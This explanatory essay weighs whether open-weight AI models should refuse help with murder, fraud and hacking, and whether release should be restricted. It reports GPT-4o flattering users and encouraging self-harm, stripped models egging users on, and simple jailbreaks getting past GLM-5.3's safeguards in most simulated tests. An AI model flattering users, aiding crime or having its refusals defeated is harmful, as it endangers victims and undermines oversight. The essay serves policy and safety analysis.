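# Open-Weight AI Models and Serious Crime: Whether Released Models Should Refuse, and Whether Release Should Be Restricted

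## What open-weight models are, and what it means for one to refuse

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model is in essence a very long calculation that takes in text and produces more text, and the weights determine what happens at each step. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, also called parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The weights contain whatever the model learned in training, from French grammar to organic chemistry, so anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and change it.

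People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. They type into an app, or a program sends requests over the internet, and the company's machines run the model and send back only the answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through apps and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, code and training data. The step that matters for misuse is in the middle, where outsiders get the model file itself.

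People often call these models "open source", which is mostly wrong. Open source would mean also releasing the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the formal definition requires. The distinction matters a good deal to scientists but hardly at all to an offender, who doesn't need to rebuild the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that access to the weights is what allows someone to repurpose a model.

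Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through inference providers, which are companies that run models on their own computers for paying customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one provider, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight.

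Hardware is one reason. The best open-weight models are too big for a single server. Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top open model on a standard index of ability, and the best that fits on one graphics processor twenty-three points below. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists GLM-5.3, one of the leading open-weight models, at 48.6 on that index. So a person who wants complete privacy at home currently has to use a less capable model. Renting cloud machines narrows the gap, but it costs money and requires an account with a provider.

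### The main families in late 2026

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above every other open-weight model on a composite of test scores. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. Z.ai, also a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in late summer. Alibaba's Qwen comes in many sizes, and developers have built more than 170,000 further models from it, according to figures from Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights, in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had reached V4.1 Flash by October 2026, when Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026) reviewed it. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, according to People's Daily's *China's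 homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

The American families include Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss, two models released in August 2025 that were OpenAI's first with open weights since 2019. The newest is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. Amazon's comparison table also lists Meta's Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4 and Inkling 2 Small as current open-weight rivals.

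### Capability, disposition and refusal

A model's capability is what it can do, while its disposition is its strong tendency to give one kind of answer rather than another, depending on who is asking and the reasons given. Refusal, which means declining a request that the model treats as harmful, is a matter of disposition. A model that refuses a request is usually still capable of fulfilling it.

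A developer first trains the model on a huge amount of text, which supplies most of its knowledge. A second stage shapes how it answers. People write example conversations, including some where the right reply is a refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make similar replies more likely. Human raters then score the model's own answers, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the main one in use. Testers also look for phrasings that get past the refusals, and the developer trains the model to refuse those too, but never quite eliminates them all.

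None of this removes the knowledge a model gained in the first stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such knowledge is hard to remove. A developer who wants to limit capability does better to act earlier through data filtering, which means leaving hazardous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Moonshot says it did something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

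A model trained to refuse can also judge a request only by its wording and whatever else the user chooses to add. Someone who asks how stalkers find an address may well be hiding from a stalker. Refusing every such question would fail people with good reasons to ask, but answering them all would sometimes help someone who intends harm.

### Which safeguards survive a download

A "safeguard" is any measure against misuse, whether trained into the weights or placed around the model. Closed services rely heavily on safeguards around the model. A filter is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them. Account monitoring covers a user's whole history, which matters because people can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and ask about each in a separate conversation. The company can then close the account. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective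 against misuse, though some attacks defeat them, and say monitoring misses some kinds of misuse.

All of that machinery belongs to the service, and a person who downloads the weights leaves it behind.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Capability | Stays, unless someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Refusal training | Disposition | Arrives with the weights, but the holder can remove it |
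| Filters on requests and answers | Traffic through a service | Absent, unless whoever runs the model installs them |
| Account monitoring and bans | Users of a service | Absent in private use; an inference provider can run its own |
| Fixes and withdrawal | The version on offer | Reach only those who choose to update |
| Licence terms | The user's legal position | Still bind on paper |

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them to remove its refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of text models. A copy altered this way is a stripped model. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it withstands such changes, and researchers still disagree about how much tamper resistance is achievable.

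Inference providers, which run open-weight models on their own servers, can filter content, keep logs and ban accounts, just as the providers of closed models can. Each provider decides whether to do so, and the model's developer can influence that decision only through the licence.

Licences are weak protection against crime, because a person planning a murder will not be deterred by breaching a contract. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sorts them into permissive licences, which let people use, modify and sell the model more or less freely, and custom licences, which add conditions. DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss carry permissive licences. Some custom licences forbid certain uses. Many of the conditions concern money, such as requiring a separate agreement for companies above a revenue threshold, and courts have tested few of them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military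 users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

### No recall, and the question of successors

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

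Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the big hosting sites still significantly hinders casual misusers. It does much less to stop determined ones, since the model can spread again from a single surviving copy.

This permanence matters mainly because each new model a company releases may be more capable than the last, under equally open terms. A developer who finds that one model gives a would-be offender almost no help can publish it without ever needing to recall it, but that finding may not hold for its successor. In figures relayed by 凤凰网, Kimi K3 solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Amazon measured Kimi K3.1 Pro, released only a hundred days later, at 77.9%. The comparison is probably fair, because the two testers got almost the same score for GLM-5.3. These scores don't measure how useful a model would be to a murderer, but they do show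 how quickly a safety judgement about one release can go out of date. Open-weight models also tend to reach the level of closed ones within months, so today's closed models give a rough preview of what anyone will be able to download next year.

Licence terms change a little between releases. According to Lambert, GLM-5.2 had a permissive licence, while GLM-5.3 has its own licence that requires a security review from companies above a $10 billion threshold. Google's Gemma dropped its use restrictions with version 4. Neither change makes a practical difference to one person with a downloaded copy.

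Analysts judging a release often ask about its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing tools, models and public information already allow. The idea is sensible, but it works less well for a series of models. If the baseline for each new model includes the one before, each added risk can look small and acceptable while the total keeps growing, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise themselves.

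### The crimes in question

Much of the worry about open weights concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Expertise is scarce in those fields, so a model that supplies it might let someone carry out an attack they otherwise could not.

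Murder, other violence against particular people, and fraud are different because people commit them every day without AI, mostly using ordinary knowledge: where somebody lives and when they are at home, what a bank's letters look like, how to sound trustworthy on the telephone. The useful measure is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the person could get without it. An alarming answer might give almost no uplift if the same facts are easy to find by searching. A model can also give real uplift without teaching the person anything, by doing the work of fraud cheaply and in bulk, such as writing messages, keeping up conversations and adapting the story to each victim. Bengio and colleagues find that the misuse of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe it is remain limited.

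A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data and still have a good general assistant, but a model trained without material on daily routines, persuasion and business correspondence would be useless. Developers who publish weights therefore have to rely mainly on refusal to guard against crimes that rely on such ordinary knowledge, even though other people can remove that safeguard.

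### Three positions and four questions

There are three broad answers to what developers should do. The first is that every released model should refuse to help with serious crimes, even though some people will remove the refusals. The second is that developers should withhold the weights of any model powerful enough to do grave harm once its refusals are removed. The third is that developers should publish the weights and the law should hold the people who commit the crimes responsible.

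Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give up for how much safety. Much of it is about four questions of fact. How much do models help people plan violence, beyond what they could find or work out without them? How much do they help people commit fraud, where cheap labour may matter more than secret knowledge? Can a model's refusals, or its lack of dangerous knowledge, last when anyone can alter its weights? Do restrictions on release keep capable models away from offenders when developers elsewhere keep publishing them, and what does everyone else lose under those restrictions?

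## The view that every released model should refuse to help with serious crimes

On 1 July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, launched a test of how readily AI models help would-be attackers. About a third of the answers gave usable help. In the group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), its executive director, Adam Hadley, says "We are not arguing for a ban on open models". Hadley instead criticises developers for "inadvertently creating models they cannot control".

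Hadley argues that developers may publish a model's weights only after training it to refuse serious crimes, and that they should be accountable for how well they do so. This argument distinguishes capability from disposition. A developer can't easily build a good chemist that knows nothing about explosives, so dangerous capability will keep rising with each successor model. Developers can test and improve disposition between releases, so it is fair to judge them on it. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category before release, check whether a model's answer changes when the user merely gives a different reason for asking, and train models to refuse more than the most recognisable threats.

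### Why developers train refusals into models they give away

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training both models to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for "illicit advice", and to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default. OpenAI expects companies that build on the models to make their own decisions about safety, so it trained the models to put the instructions of whoever runs the model first, then those of the app's developer, then those of the user. This ranking lets a company tighten the rules and makes it hard for its customers to loosen them. The two models followed the ranking less well than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. They roughly matched o4-mini at refusing forbidden requests, although the smaller one did worse on illicit and violent requests in the harder of two tests.

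DeepSeek's reason is that better reasoning lets its model produce dangerous plans with "better operational feasibility and executability", according to the ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. It rated safety as superior only with a separate risk-control system, which anyone running the weights themselves can leave out. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that DeepSeek advised developers who use open models to add similar protections to their own products.

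Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework argues that once the weights are released, safety training "is the only mitigation that continues to apply". That is slightly too strong, since the framework also counts data filtering among the most durable defences, but it is nearly right for murder and fraud, which rely on ordinary knowledge.

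OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all admit that other people can remove these refusals, so any argument for training models to refuse has to hold despite that.

### Defaults and small obstacles

The simplest argument for this view is that most people use a model unmodified, whether through an app, through an inference provider, or by downloading the standard version. This is probably true, though the evidence is indirect because, as NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, developers can't see what people ask a model that runs on their own computers. But most users aren't planning a crime, so the argument depends on whether the few who are also use the unmodified model.

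Some people surely ask for help with a crime from whatever model they already use. Someone who has used a model for months to write job applications might one night ask it how to hurt a former partner. Getting past a refusal takes some time and effort, and the person's anger sometimes passes in the meantime.

Criminologists have a well-developed version of this idea called situational crime prevention, associated mainly with Ronald Clarke. It holds that many offences depend on opportunity, so a modest increase in the effort or risk involved will prevent some of them, even if the offender's character doesn't change. The usual worry is displacement, meaning that the offender goes elsewhere. Steering locks on cars are a classic case. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car thefts fell. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971, and thieves turned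 to older ones.

The part about unskilled and impulsive people seems to carry over to language models. Tse and colleagues think that even add-on filters, which anyone holding the weights can trivially switch off, "deter unsophisticated actors". A refusal trained into the weights takes more effort to remove, so it should deter them at least as well.

However, displacement is a bigger problem for models than for cars. A thief stopped by a steering lock has to walk down the street trying other cars and may be seen, whereas a user whose request is refused can reword it or download a different model without leaving their desk. Nobody seems to have measured how many would-be offenders give up after a refusal, so the comparison with car theft gives reason to expect some effect but can't be used to estimate its size.

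The British experience does help explain why holders of this position say that *every* released model should refuse. If one developer trains its models to refuse and its rivals don't, people who are refused can choose from many other models, just as thieves could pass over the new cars for older ones without locks.

### How many requests a refusal stops

A simple formula shows what the disagreement is about:

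Requests stopped = N × r × (1 − s)

A model's refusals stop N × r × (1 − s) requests for help with serious crimes, where N is the number of such requests, r is the share the model refuses, and s is the share of refused people who then get equally good help elsewhere. Suppose people make 1,000 such requests and the model refuses 80% of them. If half of the people it refuses find equally good help elsewhere, the refusals stop 400 requests. If 95% do, they stop 40.

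| Share who get equal help elsewhere (s) | Stopped, if the model refuses 80% | Stopped, if it refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 50 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show why people who agree that models should refuse to help with murder plots can still disagree about whether refusing achieves anything. When s is 0.95, perfecting the model's refusals stops only ten more requests. Lowering s to 0.9 would stop forty more, but no single developer has much control over s.

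There is some evidence that s is high, at least for people who go looking. NPR describes a user on a cybercrime forum who asked how to get around a model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and another user recommended a way to do it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Hugging Face wanted help analysing malicious code after it was attacked. Commercial American models refused some of the work, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hugging Face is a skilled user with a legitimate purpose, but an offender can make the same switch.

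But counting only equal help lowers s, because a person who falls back on a stripped model small enough for a home computer may get worse help, or answers that are confident but wrong. s also varies between people. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 requests come from impulsive people, 30% of whom would find equal help elsewhere, and 300 from determined people, 95% of whom would. With the same 80% refusal rate, refusals stop 404 requests, about as many as in the first example, but 392 of them come from the impulsive group and only 12 from the determined one. Whether that is a good result depends on who does the harm, since many killings are impulsive but large frauds usually aren't.

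The formula also treats each request as a separate person who asks once. People rephrase refused requests, so r should be the share of requests that the model still refuses after a few attempts, which will be lower than the share it refuses at first.

### When the model does the work

A model that answers questions gives people information, which they can often find in a library. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as email or a web browser, also does work for them. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger lies in the software around a model that lets it take actions as well as answer questions.

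Fraud is the obvious example. Anybody can learn how a fake-inheritance scam works, but writing to ten thousand people and keeping up friendly conversations with the two hundred who reply takes a staff. If an AI agent refuses to do this work, the fraudster has to find and pay that staff. The usual reply to worries about AI, that the information is on the internet anyway, doesn't answer this argument, because the fraudster needs labor. An agent also gets many chances to refuse. The first message in a scam may look like ordinary marketing, but by the time a victim is hesitating over a bank transfer, the purpose is fairly plain.

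Refusal is weaker against fraud because fraudsters can plan ahead. Someone in a rage asks once, but a gang that means to run scams for a year can set up a model with its refusals removed in the first week, then make thousands of requests without being refused. So refusal probably does more to keep dabblers out of fraud than to slow down established gangs.

### Are removable refusals just theatre?

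Critics say refusals in open-weight models are for show, because they earn the developer credit for caring about safety but delay a serious offender by only an afternoon. Defenders compare refusals to door locks, which householders fit even though some people can pick them, because a lock still keeps out everyone else and slows down those who can. They add that an intruder who picked a lock will find it hard to explain away their intentions, and so will someone who went out of their way to find a model that would plan a killing.

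Comparing a model's refusals to a lock is reasonable up to a point, but each burglar has to pick a lock afresh, while one person who removes a model's refusals can post the result online for anyone to use without skill. Tse and colleagues sort possible misusers into four groups, from ordinary users up to organisations with resources like a developer's own, and argue that the interaction between the groups matters more than any one of them. Ordinary users don't have to remove the refusals themselves if a professional team does it and shares the copy. The protection that refusals provide therefore depends on the most skilled person willing to share, and hardly at all on the skill of the average offender.

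Offenders still face some obstacles, since they have to know that stripped copies exist, find one and trust that it works. With the largest models, someone has to host the stripped copy as well as make it, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. There may also be a period after a new model's release when no good stripped copy is available. In the formula, s starts low for the newest capabilities and rises as copies spread, which may take only days.

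The criticism that removable refusals are just for show is about half right. They do little to stop people who look for a way around them, but they may do a good deal to stop people who don't. It would be odd to give up that benefit because it doesn't extend to everyone.

### What the developer answers for

The arguments so far, from defaults, obstacles and labour, all depend on s. They would fail if every refused person could get the same help elsewhere, because refusals would then prevent nothing. The argument from responsibility would still hold. A pharmacist who sells poison to a customer who has announced a murder can't defend the sale by pointing to another pharmacy across the road.

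A developer is less directly involved, because it never hears the user's request, but it did choose how the model would respond. Rewarding helpfulness in training without making an exception for murder is as much a decision as training the model to refuse, and it produces a model that will help with murder.

Even if the facts in a model's answer are freely available, the developer's product adds encouragement. A search engine returns pages that other people wrote, while a model can fit a plan to the user's circumstances and then praise it. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that the worrying part of stripped models was how they egg people on, and asked listeners to imagine the effect on somebody with "no other kind of social connection". The standard objection is that a model is a tool. A programmer who opposes built-in refusals told NPR that AI is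 an information system much like a search engine, and that criminals use it for the same reason everyone else does. The comparison has some merit, since people don't blame mapmakers for burglaries, but it leaves out the encouragement.

Refusals also change who is to blame. If a developer releases a model that will help plan a killing, and someone uses it for that, the developer's choice contributed to the crime. When the released model refuses and a stranger removes the refusals, that person's deliberate act comes between the developer's choice and the crime. The law does not yet reflect this difference. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications of a published model as an open question.

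However, a developer who knows that strangers will remove a model's refusals within days of its release can't claim to be surprised when they do. If it is wrong to release a model that helps with serious crimes, then knowingly releasing one that will help after a small alteration seems at least questionable, and for a very capable model it may be just as bad. People who hold this view need some way to tell how much protection refusals give.

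### Testing refusals before release, and publishing the results

Hadley proposes that any developer releasing the weights of a leading model should try to remove the model's guardrails before release, while it can still withhold the weights, and then publish the results. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the one partial exception. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded model families of 2025 and found that only gpt-oss came with a report on deliberate tampering. For that report, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a large computing budget. It made private copies of the larger gpt-oss model without its refusals and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (Wallace,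 Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that these copies still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both fields.

METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that it had at least partly dealt with all six of the most urgent. None of the other nine model families has as good a record. However, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model would be without its refusals, and Hadley also wants to know how hard they are to remove. The trial covered biology and hacking, so it doesn't show how useful gpt-oss without refusals would be to a stalker or a fraudster.

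Testing whether refusals survive tampering would be harder to do well. Casper and colleagues warn that there is no standard procedure, and that a safeguard that resists one kind of tampering may fail against another. A developer could pick a weak attack and announce that the refusals survived it. Publishing every detail would let outsiders catch this, but it would also give people instructions for tampering. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the attack's cost and outcome, and share the method only with independent reviewers.

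Ordinary refusal rates, the r in the formula, are easier to check from outside. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that published *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched an index on 1 December 2026 that scores models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about similar subjects, so that a model can't come top by refusing everything. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without added filters, as an offender would, and one of its five tests uses common tricks for getting past refusals. The index starts with harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out areas such as manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. That is a sensible place to begin, but much fraud consists of persuasion that would look innocent in another setting.

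Nobody currently requires developers to do any of this. They decide for themselves whether to release a model, with no shared standards, as the Centre for Future Generations observes, and the American government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026). There are signs that developers' positions are changing. Z.ai's 2025 documentation for GLM-4.5 did not mention tampering tests, but the framework the company co-wrote in November 2026 calls them a necessary step before an open release.

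Publishing the results would also challenge the position. A developer might find that its model's refusals can be removed in an afternoon and that the model is very capable. Hadley accepts that the proportionate response may then be a controlled release or no release at all.

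## The view that powerful models should be withheld when their refusals can be removed

Hadley would withhold a model only as a last resort, when the developer's own tests go badly. Others think such cases are normal for the most capable models. They want developers to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and to ask whether the model would be safe to release without them.

The idea is older than today's models. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks very weak, because it worried about spam and fake news. In a 2023 paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. But Seger also said in 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a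 mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

### The argument in steps

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals.
2. Nobody can take published weights back.
3. Successor models grow more capable, so copies without refusals grow more dangerous.
4. A developer that offers a model only as a closed service can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model.
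5. So above some level of capability, developers should withhold the weights or delay publishing them.

Step 1 is well supported. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, goes further, saying that trained-in guardrails offer "little to no defense" once the weights are public. That claim is too strong for impulsive users, who may give up when a model refuses. But supporters of withholding worry mainly about the few people who would cause a disaster, and those people will look for a copy with the refusals removed.

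Step 2 is true, and it matters because a developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, but one who publishes can't reverse the decision. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for five years, with a one-in-ten chance that it also does harm worth 40 a year. Publishing at once is worth 6 a year on average, or 30 in total. If the developer instead waits a year, finds out whether the model is harmful, and publishes only if it isn't, there is a nine-in-ten chance of four years' benefits, which is worth 36 on average. So waiting can be right even when the expected benefits of publishing at once exceed the expected harm. But if the developer learns nothing during the year, waiting reduces the expected total from 30 to 24.

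Step 3 holds for general ability, but dangerous abilities improve at different rates. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. In June, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 may have been much worse at biology, but only four months separated the developer's doubts about a closed model from the release of a downloadable one that matched it in at least one dangerous field.

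The powers in step 4 work only if the company uses them well, and none of them would apply to a thief who stole the weights. But the developer of a closed service sees how people try to misuse the model, so it is more likely to learn something from a year of waiting, and that advantage affects the calculation above.

The conclusion also depends on two claims that the steps leave out: that publishing does more harm than good, and that offenders could not get an equally capable model from another developer.

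### An estimate of the cost

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons, above all biological ones. The writer guesses that publishing the weights of models with that ability would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had it.

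Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. The writer estimates that Covid killed around 30 million people and that such models might raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points. The writer admits that the estimate of 100,000 is rough, and it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. At $1 million to $10 million a life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The writer doubts that publishing a model, rather than selling access to it, is worth that much to the economy.

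Yet the writer concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside big companies study and retrain models, which may help make later, far more powerful systems safe, and they show more people what AI can do. The writer puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from that and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would offset the deaths it caused if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. Someone who thought the danger was a thousand times smaller would need a reduction of one part in sixteen, which seems far too much to expect from publishing models.

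So the conclusion depends mostly on how likely a takeover is, which has little to do with open weights. One commenter also questioned the benefit, saying safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, developers could publish small models and withhold the largest with little loss to safety research.

The writer doesn't campaign for release, which would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against it at this level of capability. The advice would change for models that could speed up AI research progress to about one and a half times its current rate, or that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The writer accepts that publishing becomes a mistake above some level of capability, but sets that level higher than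 most supporters of withholding would.

### GLM-5.3 and the hacking threshold

Hacking is a real test of the argument, because a published model has now come close to one that its developer withheld. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build complete working attacks on its own. The research group Epoch AI agrees that this was a big jump, based on its own index of hacking tests. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of 29 September, says that comparable models have now reached attackers too.

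Open-weight models overtook one another quickly that summer. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it roughly matched Anthropic's restricted model at spotting flaws. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 in tests by CAISI, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August.

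GLM-5.3 differs most from its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in its ability to turn a flaw into an attack, which is harder than spotting the flaw. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's scores. In one test, which asked models to take full control of a program, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. In another, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers see the rise from zero as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

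There were only four successes, and if the two GLM models were equally good, GLM-5.3 would get all four by chance about one time in sixteen. Other testers' results make luck a less likely explanation. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model.

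It is less clear how close GLM-5.3 came to the leading closed models. Vonk reports that CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models and scored it at 9.4% on one attack-building test, where the leader scored 44.4%. CAISI counted the best of three tries and gave credit for partial attacks, while Anthropic counted only complete ones.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after launch while it finished its safety work. It also screened risky requests, monitored the model's activity and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Of these safeguards, only the training remains in a downloaded copy. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison makes Claude's training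 look somewhat stronger than it is, because two of the three techniques need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, as Vonk points out. The result is still good evidence for step 4, since a closed service can withhold that access from users.

Vonk also notes that Anthropic sells closed models, competes with cheap open ones, and ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. That is a reason to rely more on CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute, though their results are consistent with Anthropic's on whether GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model yet.

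Later events are harder to interpret. A few weeks after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, because the leak would only have sped up an existing rise in hacking incidents. A run of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert adds that finding a flaw is only one step in a crime. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

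Two months is too short to show that the release was harmless, because criminals need time to build a business around a new tool and victims often discover break-ins late. The evidence so far does count against the most alarming forecasts. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin saying in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". What has happened so far fits a costly increase in an existing problem better than it fits that forecast.

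### Whether the argument reaches murder and fraud

Supporters of withholding mostly talk about mass killing and attacks on computer systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and AI, bases its account of terrorism on biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and others published in October 2026, has the same scope. It starts from a hypothetical major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI's help, and works backwards to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have led to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions, which are useful because people in this debate can nearly always say that the disaster has yet to come.

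An ordinary murder or a romance scam is outside that scope. But the reasoning doesn't require one huge event, and a single condition covers both kinds of harm. Withholding is worth it when

c × v × (1 − s) > B

where c is the number of extra crimes a year that a published model would make possible if nothing else could replace it, v is the harm each one does, s is the share that offenders would commit anyway with the help of another model, and B is what everyone else loses each year by not having the weights. For a pandemic c is tiny and v enormous. In the LessWrong post's estimate, about 0.0033 extra pandemics a year at 30 million deaths each make 100,000 deaths. For fraud c could be in the millions and v a few thousand dollars.

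Murder fails this test fairly clearly. The world has somewhat more than 400,000 homicides a year, so a release would have to raise the total by almost a quarter to match the post's figure. Many killings involve little planning, and a lack of advice seldom stops people from committing the rest. A smaller rise would still be terrible and could in principle exceed B, but it would have to come from something only the newest models can do, and it is hard to say what that would be. Perhaps the closest thing to an extension of the argument is an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026), which urges AI companies to give conventional terrorist attacks a similar level of importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It recommends that they hire experts on such attacks, a much weaker measure than withholding a model because it might help one person kill another.

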